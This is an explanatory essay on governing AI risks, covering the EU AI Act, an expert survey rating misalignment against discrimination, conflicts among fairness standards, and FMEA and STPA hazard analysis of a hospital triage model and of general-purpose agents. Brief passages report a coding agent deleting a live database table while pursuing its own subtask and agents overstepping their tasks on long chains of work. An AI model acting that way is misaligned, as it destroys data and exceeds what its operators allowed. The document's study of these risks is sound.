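The European Union's AI Act covers the risks in different articles but makes one company, the system's provider, responsible for all of them. A model that judges whether people are creditworthy counts as high-risk, so our lender would have to comply if it built its own model and used it in the EU.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks that arise when people use it as intended. This answers Khlaaf's objection that a system can do what its designers want and still cause harm. Article 10 requires the provider to examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

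Alignment has no article of its own, but Article 10 covers part of it by requiring providers to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. If the makers of the hospital algorithm had done this, they would have written down that they were using medical cost as a measure of medical need, and a reviewer could have questioned that choice.

The articles also overlap. Article 15, on robustness, requires systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence their future inputs. If a lender trains a new model every year on its own past decisions, its system might not count as one that continues to learn. Article 10 would still apply, because it requires providers to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs affect later inputs. Under Article 9, providers must also consider how the requirements interact. A company could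 still assign Article 10 to its data team and Article 15 to its security team, but it would have a legal reason to make the two teams coordinate.

The EU separates the risks more sharply for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers can follow its voluntary code of practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. For the most advanced models, the code lists four systemic risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, but the code includes discriminatory bias, along with misalignment and unreliability, among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risks. It also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a developer could choose to assess large-scale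 discrimination.

Under this division, responsibility for hidden bias could fall to the company less able to find its cause. Suppose a firm builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, which associates a dialect with low ability. The association probably comes from the developer's training text, but the developer's compulsory assessments concern weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The firm must check its hiring tool for bias, but it usually cannot inspect the model's training data. The Act requires developers to give such firms information about a model's capabilities and limitations, but this information would help only if the developer had tested for this kind of bias.

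No one yet knows whether these divisions work in practice. The duties for general-purpose models already apply. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk AI start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until these duties start, regulators will have no compliance records to show whether companies examine bias and robustness together.

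## Whether the three risks can be weighed on one scale

A government that assigns the risks to different bodies, or a company that splits them between a data team and a security team, still has to decide how much money to give each one. Both need some way to compare wrongly refused loans with, say, a small chance of mass deaths. Saeri and colleagues attempted such a comparison in June 2026, when they published 272 experts' ratings of 24 AI risks on a single scale of severity.

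### How the experts rated the risks

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw how the whole panel had answered and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

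For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that nobody takes additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumes that organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts. The scale covers ten areas of harm, and the table shows three of them.

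| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
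| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression at global scale |

Each row works as an exchange rate. Institutionalised discrimination, for example, counts the same as 1 to 99 casualties.

The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual and 9% with mitigations. They put the chance with mitigations between 5% and 10% for each of discrimination, unequal performance, and lack of capability or robustness. None of these four risks was among the five with the highest mean severity under business as usual, so their means were at most 3.44 out of 5. In the experts' estimates, mitigations lowered mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk.

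Discrimination may have come so close to misalignment because catastrophic discrimination on this scale means oppression across the world, and experts could also count deaths and financial losses. One expert cited the deliberate use of AI against minorities such as the Uyghurs, and estimated that unintentional bias in hiring, insurance and lending costs over 2 billion dollars a year.

### Why the ratings are hard to compare

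Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries in a row may not be equally bad. Their scale puts permanent authoritarian rule level with one million deaths, but they suggest it might be closer to 100 million. The levels are also very wide. Human extinction would kill over 8,000 times as many people as a disaster with a million deaths, yet the scale rates both as catastrophic. Many people who worry about misalignment have extinction in mind, so the scale leaves out their strongest reason for putting misalignment first.

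Mean severity distorts the comparison further, because it treats the steps between levels as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, and another has an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3. Measured in deaths, the first would kill at most 99 people and the second at least half a million on average.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, shows the probability of catastrophic harm by default. This measure avoids the problem with means but ignores all lesser harm. One expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm under business as usual, which leaves a zero chance of catastrophe, so that answer would count as zero in a ranking by catastrophe alone.

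Experts rated only the risks in their own field, so different people rated different risks. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 127 in capability and robustness, 100 in discrimination and 89 in unequal performance. A gap between two ratings could therefore come from differences between the raters, who may be especially worried about the subject they work on. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

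The percentages are beliefs, not measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues note that the panel members were not forecasters with a track record, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Even for the five risks with the highest mean severity, the 95% intervals under business as usual were 9 to 13 points wide. Misalignment and discrimination differ by at most four points, which is too little to rank them.

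The ratings also do not add up to a total. One expert on misalignment described a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database while pursuing one of its own subtasks, but another analyst could record the same event as a lack of robustness. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they say catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

### The same total, spread differently

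Even with perfect measurements, a total would not show who suffers the harm. An expert on unequal performance gave the example of eGFR, an estimate of kidney function. Some versions overestimate how well the kidneys work in certain groups of patients, so fewer of these patients get transplants and more die waiting. The expert also observed that some companies would gain from unequal performance while others lost, and asked whether the gains and losses cancel out. In a total, they cancel out regardless of who gains and who loses.

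Two hypothetical lending systems show what a total can leave out. Each assesses 10,000 people who would repay, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B.

| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused in group A | 450 (5%) | 180 (2%) |
| Wrongly refused in group B | 50 (5%) | 320 (32%) |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

A lender that looked only at totals would have no reason to prefer either system. But under the uneven one, a reliable person in group B is 16 times as likely to be turned away as a reliable person in group A.

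One way to take this into account is to give more weight to harm that falls on people who are already worse off. If group B is poorer and each refusal there counts as w refusals in group A, the even system scores 450 + 50w and the uneven one 180 + 320w. The even system is better for any w above 1. Now suppose the developer improves the uneven system so that it wrongly refuses only 90 people in group A. Its total falls to 410, which makes it the better system if every refusal counts the same. The ranking reverses when

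90 + 320w > 450 + 50w

which is true for any w above 4/3. The choice of system thus depends on whether a refusal in group B is more than a third worse than one in group A. The number of refusals can't settle that. If group B consisted of well-paid doctors who had just moved to the area and could easily borrow elsewhere, w should probably be below 1.

Another way is to set a ceiling on the risk to any group. With a ceiling of 10%, the uneven system fails both before and after the improvement, and nobody has to choose a weight. But a system that wrongly refused 9% of each group would pass, even though that is 900 people instead of 410. A ceiling makes most sense as a first test, with totals used to choose among the systems that pass.

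The same problem arises when we compare everyday harm with catastrophe. Suppose a faulty kidney estimate causes 100 deaths every year, and a misaligned system has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Both cause 100 expected deaths a year. The faulty estimate harms patients whom the health system already serves badly. The misaligned system would probably harm nobody within a lifetime, but a catastrophe could also destroy the hospitals and governments that survivors would need. The kidney estimate is more urgent if we give extra weight to harm to the worse-off, but the misaligned system is more urgent if we set a limit on the chance of catastrophe.

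### When fairness standards conflict

Fairness alone can be hard to put on one scale, because people measure it by conflicting standards. Critics of COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict reoffending, objected that its errors fell unequally on different groups. According to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), the tool's owner, Northpointe, showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate in every group. Both sides could be right, because calibration and equal error rates generally cannot hold together when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another. Kleinberg and colleagues proved this, as did Chouldechova in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

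In the earlier loan example, 60 of every 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 80 of every 100 in group B. Suppose the lender wants three rates to be equal across the groups: the approval rate among applicants who would repay, the approval rate among those who would default, and the repayment rate among those approved. If it keeps its decisions for group A, it can match any two of these rates in group B, but not all three.

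| | Group A | Group B, repayment rate differs | Group B, approval of defaulters differs | Group B, approval of reliable people differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 of 60 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 27 of 80 (34%) |
| Would default, approved | 6 of 40 (15%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Approved people who repay | 54 of 60 (90%) | 72 of 75 (96%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

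The reason is arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those people whom the lender approves, and v the share of approved people who repay. In a group of n people, the lender approves pnt who repay and pnt(1 − v)/v who default. Dividing the second number by the (1 − p)n people who would default gives f, the share of defaulters approved:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

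The first term is 1.5 for group A and 4 for group B. If v and t are the same in both groups, f must be about 2.7 times (4/1.5) as high in group B as in group A. This does not hold if the lender approves nobody who would default, which makes f zero in both groups, or if it approves nobody at all.

Kleinberg and colleagues' version concerns scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who repay. Suppose people who repay have an average score of x in both groups, and people who default have an average of y in both. Then

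0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the model predicts every case correctly. An imperfect model can meet all the conditions only if the groups repay at the same rate.

How much this matters depends on how far the groups' repayment rates differ. If 62 of every 100 people in group B would repay, instead of 80, the lender could approve 90% of reliable people and 15% of defaulters in both groups. About 90.7% of the approved people in group B would then repay, compared with 90% in group A, a gap few people would object to.

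With larger differences, "align the model with fairness" is an incomplete instruction. Better data and training can reduce errors, but they cannot satisfy all three standards without perfect prediction. Each version of group B's results in the table is aligned with two of the lender's wishes but not the third. The lender has to say which standard can be relaxed, and by how much. For example, a developer could follow an instruction to equalise the groups' approval rates, both among reliable people and among defaulters, while keeping the groups' repayment rates among approved people within seven points of each other.

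Keeping calibration as the only requirement would be a poor solution. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* notes that someone can make a score look calibrated by ignoring information about a favoured group. If the lender wanted to favour group B, where 80% repay, it could ignore all other information about the group's members and give each of them a score of 0.8. The scores would be calibrated, and with a cut-off of 0.7 everyone in group B would get a loan, including the 20% who would default. The lender would still check the finances of applicants in group A.

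The conflict also affects severity ratings, because experts who use different standards may rate the same system's unfairness differently.

### Rights, losses and budgets

Some people object to any exchange rate between discrimination and other losses, however carefully chosen. If a woman has a right not to lose a job because of her race, her employer can't justify dismissing her by showing that this saved money. Putting both on one scale implies that a large enough saving would outweigh the wrong. Saeri and colleagues recognise the difficulty and ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression, which their scale equates with 1 to 99 casualties. They adopted a common scale anyway to cover many kinds of harm.

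It also matters who decides how much each risk counts relative to the others. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America and about 1% from Africa. The panel consisted of specialists, but they judged AI users and members of the public to be the most vulnerable to these risks.

The objection that rights shouldn't be weighed against other interests is strongest for deliberate discrimination and weaker for unequal errors that nobody intended. Discrimination law often allows an employer to keep a test that screens out more people from one group if the job requires it, which already involves weighing one interest against another. A lender also usually can't meet every fairness standard at once, so people can't have an absolute right to all of them.

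The main reply is that organisations with limited budgets have to rank the risks anyway. Saeri and colleagues cite NIST's point that organisations must set priorities because their resources are limited. If a lender spends 900,000 dollars on testing for attacks and 100,000 on testing for bias, it has ranked the two, even if nobody wrote down a reason. If the lender uses an explicit scale, the people affected can at least dispute it.

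Setting a budget requires more than a ranking of harms. Suppose attacks cost a lender's customers a million dollars a year and unfair refusals cost them 200,000. If another 100,000 dollars of work could reduce the losses from attacks by 20,000 dollars or those from unfair refusals by 150,000, the lender should spend it on unfair refusals, even though they are the smaller risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures work or what they cost, and they acknowledge that their priorities therefore reflect danger and not value for money.

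A budget can also include limits that no saving may override. Saeri and colleagues say a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, and they cite guidelines for American dams as examples. A lender could likewise forbid loan refusals based on race, whatever the cost, then rank its other risks by how much harm each dollar prevents. This meets most of the rights-based objection. But if the lender can't afford to meet all its limits, it still has to decide which one to break first.

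## How to carry out one risk analysis for all three

Before a hospital or a lender can set limits and budgets for its risks, it has to find out how its system could fail, whom each failure would harm and what would prevent it. A single analysis can cover robustness, alignment and fairness in seven steps:

1. State what the system is for and whom it affects.
2. List the hazards.
3. Trace each hazard to the harm it could do to each group.
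4. Test groups and conditions together.
5. Look for causes that several hazards share.
6. Choose measures and check their side effects.
7. Monitor the system in use, and repeat earlier steps when something changes.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans and move urgent patients to the front of the queue. The hospital trained the model on old records, which label patients as urgent if a doctor admitted them within two days. The patients belong to two groups, A and B, and there is a 20% chance that the hospital will replace its scanner before next year's patients arrive.

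### The purpose and the people affected

The hospital should state the purpose as finding everyone who is seriously ill. If it wrote "predict which patients doctors will admit", it would only restate what the model learned to do, and a reviewer would have no reason to look for a gap between admission and need, like the gap Obermeyer and colleagues found between medical cost and need.

The next task is to list the people affected and what each could lose. This is the first step of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems in which people, software and machines interact. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, an agent that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Besides the usual losses, such as death and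 injury, they included social ones, such as loss of privacy or diversity.

Yet the losses they listed for the two medical systems did not include unequal treatment of patients. Unequal treatment is also missing from the four losses in Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, which uses STPA to study how doctors work with diagnostic AI. An analyst who starts from such a list can still discover that a system might miss an illness, but nothing prompts them to ask which patients would be affected. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that the method can't force anyone to be thorough, though a written list lets others see and challenge an omission. Our hospital should therefore include the loss "seriously ill patients in one group wait longer than equally ill patients in the other".

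### Two ways to list hazards

Engineers have used failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, since the 1940s. They divide a process into steps, ask how each step could go wrong, and work out the effects and causes of each failure. They then give the failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity (S), occurrence (O) and how hard it would be to detect (D). The product is the risk priority number:

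RPN = S × O × D

One way the scan-reading step at the hospital can fail is that the model marks an urgent patient as routine. The analysts might score this 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, because nobody looks at routine scans for weeks. The risk priority number is then 216. If a doctor checked a sample of routine scans every day, the detection score might fall to 4 and the risk priority number to 108.

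FMEA can overlook robustness if analysts define occurrence too narrowly. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* defines it as the estimated frequency of a failure "under normal operating conditions". An analyst using this definition would leave out the new scanner. The risk priority number also doesn't show who is harmed, and it can be the same for a rare, severe failure and a frequent, minor one. The hospital can reduce these problems by giving each failure a separate row for each group and condition, and by showing the three scores alongside the number.

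STPA concentrates on how the parts of a system control one another. It has four stages:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each action, ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to perform it, to perform it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
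4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why someone might take an unsafe action. Common reasons are missing feedback and a mistaken belief about the system.

In the hospital, the imaging department chooses the scanner, a software team maintains the model, and doctors decide whom to see. One unsafe control action is installing a new scanner before the software team has tested the model on it. The diagram would also show missing feedback, because the software team receives records of admissions but never learns about patients who went home and got worse. Each department may do its own job correctly, so an FMEA of the model alone would probably miss both problems.

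Experience in radiotherapy supports looking at the whole process. According to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, a report by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine found that treatment errors came more often from workflow failures than from equipment and software.

Analysts should also read about what has gone wrong elsewhere, because developers' documents can lack detail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 461,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, from Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. Both developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation compared with the prominence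 of these risks in a database of real incidents. But the database relies on news reports, so it is unlikely to include a gap between patient groups that no hospital has measured.

### What trials on AI systems found

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), the most informative comparison of FMEA and STPA, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both methods to image generators. They interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems and held workshops with 15 artists. They then carried out both analyses at each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the generator with safety filters, and using it to plan a film.

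The FMEA identified 22 possible failures in data preparation, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. In one, a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words used by particular social groups, making the generator less useful to artists from those groups. Because the filter would fail on unfamiliar input and harm some groups more than others, a single row in the analysis would cover both robustness and fairness.

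The STPA of the same stage also produced 22 entries. It found some of the same filter problems, as well as failures between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the engineers to build the necessary filters. This one delay could lead to all three listed hazards: poor-quality data, harmful content and a lack of diversity. Separate audits of quality and diversity could each have found a symptom but missed the delay.

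These results show that the methods can identify relevant hazards without changing their original rules, but not how many hazards they miss. Rismani and colleagues did the analyses themselves, spent 10 to 12 hours on each, and compared their findings with published research and news reports. They acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not happened. A stronger trial would have several teams analyse a system before its release and then count how many of its later failures each team had predicted.

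The medical trials suggest that auditing only the model can give false reassurance. In the case of premature babies, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon traced a possible death to an imperfect alert combined with a doctor who trusted it too much or misread it. A fairness or accuracy audit of the alert model could show acceptable performance and miss this risk. The researchers also found that control can shift to the model. If a hospital requires doctors to follow the alert, the model in effect directs them, even if the manual describes it as advice.

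Hagiwara and colleagues examined this kind of interaction in more detail and found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, including doctors accepting a diagnosis without checking it and doctors ignoring the system entirely. They excluded data quality and algorithm failures, so the same analysis of our hospital would miss the problems with the scanner and the labels. They have built a prototype screen to reduce the risks but have not yet tested its usability with doctors, so we don't know whether it prevents mistakes.

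Both methods take time and depend on the analyst's experience. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, therefore had medical physicists, engineers and software developers use four language models to suggest failures in a system that plans radiotherapy. But a tool that helps with safety analysis can also be a hazard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description, and that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors. A hospital that used a language model to suggest hazards would still need people to check the list and look for gaps.

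### An objection to methods designed for hardware

Khlaaf argues that FMEA and similar methods are unsuitable for AI because engineers designed them for parts that fail at random. A factory can test thousands of pumps and calculate how often one breaks. But software failures are systematic, so each has a definite cause and will recur until someone changes the design. FMEA also focuses on components, so it can miss failures caused by how components interact.

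Backup systems illustrate the difference. Suppose two alarms each fail 30% of the time, independently. Both will fail only 9% of the time. But if the model misses 30% of urgent patients in group B after the scanner change, a second copy of it will miss the same patients. The combined failure rate will still be 30%, not the 9% an engineer would calculate by treating the copies as independent.

Rismani and colleagues used FMEA to examine the steps in a process, and many of the failures they found were systematic, such as a filter with the wrong threshold. This suggests that FMEA is useful for finding failures in AI systems, even though nobody can measure how often they occur, as one can with a pump's failures. The objection to the occurrence score still stands, because the score is a guess unless someone has tested the model in the relevant conditions.

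The two positions are compatible in practice. Khlaaf recommends basing a broad assessment on system-level methods, and accepts FMEA as the part that covers component defects, with STPA as a further technique for failures that come from interactions. The hospital could start with STPA to map the departments and their decisions, then use FMEA to examine individual steps, such as reading a scan. Rismani and colleagues also recommend starting STPA earlier, because the relationships between parts of a system are often harder to change than the parts.

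### Tracing each hazard to the people it harms

Khlaaf proposes a hazard table with a field for protected characteristics, such as race or disability, alongside fields for the application, the people involved, the part of the system and the assets at stake. One sample entry covers a skin-cancer classifier whose training data leave out part of the population. The trigger is using the classifier on non-white skin, and the possible effect is more missed cancers. This entry records both a change of conditions and an unequal harm without counting the same patients twice.

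The hospital's table might begin like this:

| Hazard | When it takes effect | Who is most exposed | Usual heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on features of the old scanner's images | After a scanner change | Group B, which had few scans in the training data | Robustness |
| The records treat admission as the sign of urgent need | In all conditions | Seriously ill people who went home | Alignment |
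| Doctors stop checking patients marked as routine | In busy periods | Any group whose urgent patients the model often misses | Reliance on AI |

Unfair treatment has no row of its own because each of the three hazards can cause it. Some systems would need such a row, for instance if someone had deliberately designed the model to put group B at the back of the queue. The third row also shows how hazards can combine. A doctor's check would catch many of the patients the model misses, so the first two hazards become more dangerous if doctors stop checking.

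### Testing groups and conditions together

The hospital expects 1,000 patients next year whom its records would label as urgent, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The table shows how many of them the model would miss. The hospital could fill in the second row before buying a scanner by using scans from another hospital that already has the new type, provided it checks that the patients are similar.

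| | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 45 of 900 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| After the scanner change | 72 of 900 (8%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 102 of 1,000 (10.2%) |

A fairness team that tested the groups with the old scanner would find no gap. A robustness team that tested all the patients together with the new scanner would find that the miss rate had risen from 5% to 10.2%. Both results would be correct, but neither team would learn that the model misses 30% of urgent patients in group B with the new scanner. The same total of 102 misses could also mean that the model missed every urgent patient in group B and only two in group A. To rule this out, the hospital needs a crossed test, which measures each group in each condition.

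The expected number of misses takes the 20% chance of a new scanner into account:

Group A: 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 72 = 50.4

Group B: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10

Group A has about five times as many expected misses because it has nine times as many patients. But an urgent patient in group B has a 10% chance of being missed, compared with 5.6% in group A. The hospital should keep the figures for each condition as well, since they show that the difference comes entirely from the new scanner.

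### Patients whom the labels leave out

Now suppose 25 more people in group B urgently needed care but went home because they could not afford to miss work. No doctor admitted them, so the records marked them as routine. The model learned from these records and misses all 25, whichever scanner is used.

This changes the earlier fairness result. In usual conditions, the model misses 30 of 125 urgent patients in group B (5 labelled and 25 unlabelled), or 24%, compared with 5% in group A if its labels are complete. The fairness test showed no gap because it used the same faulty labels as the training. The crossed test has the same weakness because it can count misses only among patients someone has recognised as urgent.

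To find the others, the hospital needs evidence beyond its labels. It could have doctors examine a random sample of the group B patients whom the records mark as routine. If 25 out of 1,000 such patients are actually urgent, a sample of 20 would include no urgent patients about 60% of the time. A sample of 200 would include about five on average, and the chance of finding none would be under 1%.

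With the omitted patients included, the model is expected to miss 10 + 25 = 35 of the 125 patients in group B. The hospital is considering two repairs. A robustness repair would keep the miss rate for labelled patients at 5% with either scanner. A label repair would train the model on need instead of admission, so it would recognise the 25 omitted patients as well as it recognises the others in group B.

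| Repair | Labelled patients missed, of 100 | Omitted patients missed, of 25 | Total missed, of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | 35 (28%) |
| Robustness only | 5 | 25 | 30 (24%) |
| Label only | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 (10%) |
| Both | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 (5%) |

The robustness repair alone prevents 5 expected misses, and the label repair alone prevents 22.5. Making both repairs prevents 28.75, which is 1.25 more than the sum of the two. This is because the robustness repair can help the 25 omitted patients only after the label repair has trained the model to recognise them. The robustness repair then lowers their chance of being missed from 10% to 5%, which prevents another 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 misses.

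This can change which repairs a hospital funds. If the robustness repair costs 60,000 dollars, the hospital pays 12,000 dollars per miss prevented when it makes only that repair, but 9,600 when it makes the label repair first. A hospital willing to spend up to 10,000 dollars per miss prevented would reject the robustness repair in the first case and approve it in the second. Two teams that each assessed one repair could therefore make the wrong decision even with accurate figures.

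Gains can also overlap. Suppose a second doctor reviews every patient in group B whom the model marks as routine, and catches half of the misses. On its own, this would prevent 17.5 of the 35 misses. Adding the label repair's 22.5 would give 40, which is more than the total number of misses. Together, the two measures would prevent 28.75 misses and leave 6.25, because the repaired model no longer misses some of the patients the doctor would have caught.

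### Shared causes and side effects

The scanner and label problems might have a common cause. Suppose group B mostly lives in a district far from the hospital, where people have insecure jobs. They come in less often, so the training data contain few of their scans, and they are more likely to go home when they should stay. A local clinic that scanned more people and followed up those who went home would provide better data for fixing both problems. The hospital would still have to correct its old records and retrain the model.

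Rismani, Dobbe and Moon describe how to search for such causes by tracing each loss back through the control structure. In their example of a misdiagnosis, the fault might lie in data collection, the model, a doctor's understanding of the alert, or some combination. Tracing also shows who can correct the fault. In our hospital, the software team could retrain the model, but only the managers could open a clinic.

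Before adopting a repair, the hospital should repeat the crossed test for every group, including those the repair was not meant to help. Earlier trials of adversarial training and of fairness corrections showed that an improvement in one place could make things worse elsewhere. Khlaaf similarly recommends rescoring the hazards after each set of measures until no unacceptable risk remains.

The hospital also has to check effects outside the model. Suppose its doctors can see 60 urgent patients a day. The repaired model is more cautious, so it misses fewer urgent cases but marks 80 patients a day as urgent. Twenty of them will have to wait, some longer than they would have before the repair, and some of the twenty may be seriously ill. The hospital could add staff or rank patients within the urgent group, but it would notice the need only if it tracked waiting times as well as the model's errors.

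### Small groups, missing data and unknown probabilities

Crossed tests can quickly leave too few patients in each combination. Four ethnic groups, three age bands, two sexes and five conditions make 120 combinations, so a hospital with 1,000 urgent patients would have an average of about eight in each. Suppose it has ten urgent patients in group B with scans from the new machine, and the model misses three of them. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which includes group A's 8%. Even if the model missed none of the ten, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

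The hospital should therefore use its list of hazards to choose which combinations to test, and collect more cases for those. If engineers suspect that the new scanner changes image contrast, age and body size may matter more than religion. The hospital can combine several years of data or share data with other hospitals, though the conditions may then differ. For combinations that still have too few cases, it should report the interval, because readers could easily mistake a phrase like "no significant difference" for evidence of equal treatment.

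Many hospitals don't know which group a patient belongs to. They can ask patients to volunteer the information for a test, or guess from something like an address, but guessing usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose the hospital assigns 100 of the urgent patients to group B by address, and only 60 of them really belong to it. The other 40 members of group B end up among the 900 patients assigned to group A. If the model's errors depend only on a patient's true group, the test after the scanner change will find these rates:

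Assigned to B: (60 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.08) / 100 = 21.2%

Assigned to A: (40 × 0.30 + 860 × 0.08) / 900 ≈ 9.0%

The gap appears to be about 12 percentage points instead of 22. If the hospital knew how often its guesses were wrong, it could correct the estimate, so even a small sample of patients who state their own group would be valuable. The hospital could also search for clusters of missed patients without using groups. This might show that many of them came from one district, but it could not show that the hospital treats the groups equally.

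Probabilities are often unknown as well. Khlaaf describes the likelihood of AI failures as an open problem and does not offer a way to calculate it. But the hospital may not need a precise figure. If q is the probability of a scanner change, the repairs prevent these numbers of expected misses when done alone:

Robustness repair: 25q

Label repair: 23.75 − 6.25q

The label repair prevents more misses than the robustness repair whenever q is below 0.76. If the costs were similar, experts who disagreed about whether q was 5% or 50% could still agree to do the label repair first. They would disagree more about the robustness repair, which prevents about one miss if q is 5% and 12.5 if q is 50%.

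If the hospital can't estimate even a rough range for the probability, it can set a requirement for each condition. For example, it could refuse to use the model with any scanner on which the model misses more than 10% of urgent patients in any group. With complete labels and a 30% miss rate for group B, the new scanner would fail this requirement however likely the purchase was. If the hospital tests the model before the purchase, it also has little need to estimate the probability, because it can require the repair before buying the scanner.

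### Monitoring

Once the model is in use, the hospital should record results by group and condition, and keep sampling patients whom the model marks as routine. It should decide in advance what will trigger a new analysis, such as a new scanner, a retrained model or a change in the patients, because the old analysis may no longer be correct. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that updates to AI systems or new uses of them can outpace the existing safeguards, a kind of loss scenario that traditional STPA does not usually consider.

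An automatic warning can help only if it is selective. Hagiwara and colleagues propose warning doctors when different methods of explaining a diagnosis disagree. They tested the idea on 40 images of skin lesions and treated agreement of 0.4 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, as low. Two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average agreement of only 0.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so most images would fall well below 0.4. A warning based on these methods would probably appear for nearly every patient, and doctors would soon learn to ignore it. Two other methods, which use concepts instead of areas of the image, had an average agreement of 0.70. A warning based on them might work better, but Hagiwara and colleagues did not test whether low agreement predicts wrong diagnoses.

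### General-purpose agents

A triage model does one job in conditions that a hospital can mostly describe. A general-purpose agent might answer patients' emails, change appointments and write software, so nobody can list in advance all the conditions it will work in. The procedure still applies to the agent, but some steps carry over better than others.

The purpose has to be narrower than "help with office work". Khlaaf recommends assessing each intended use separately, and notes that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. When Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed image generators, they found "use of the demo" too vague and instead examined creating and publishing a particular storyboard. The hospital could analyse the use of an agent to change appointments, and forbid other uses until it had analysed them too.

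STPA describes hazards as dangerous states of the system, so they can carry over without a list of conditions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies the method to advanced AI, defines a hazard as a state that will lead to a loss when combined with the worst conditions outside the system. It then reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as that safeguards must always match or exceed the capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. At the hospital, the hazard might be that the agent can delete medical records without approval. The constraint is that it must not be able to do so, whether the cause would be a malicious email, a misunderstood request or something nobody has imagined.

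Crossed testing carries over only partly. The hospital can vary a few conditions it knows matter, such as task length or the clarity of the instructions, and cross them with the language or dialect patients write in. OpenAI found that its agents overstepped their task more often when the chain of work was longer, so the hospital could check whether this increase is greater for requests in a second language. A good result would apply only to the conditions tested, so the hospital should start with few permissions and add more as evidence accumulates.

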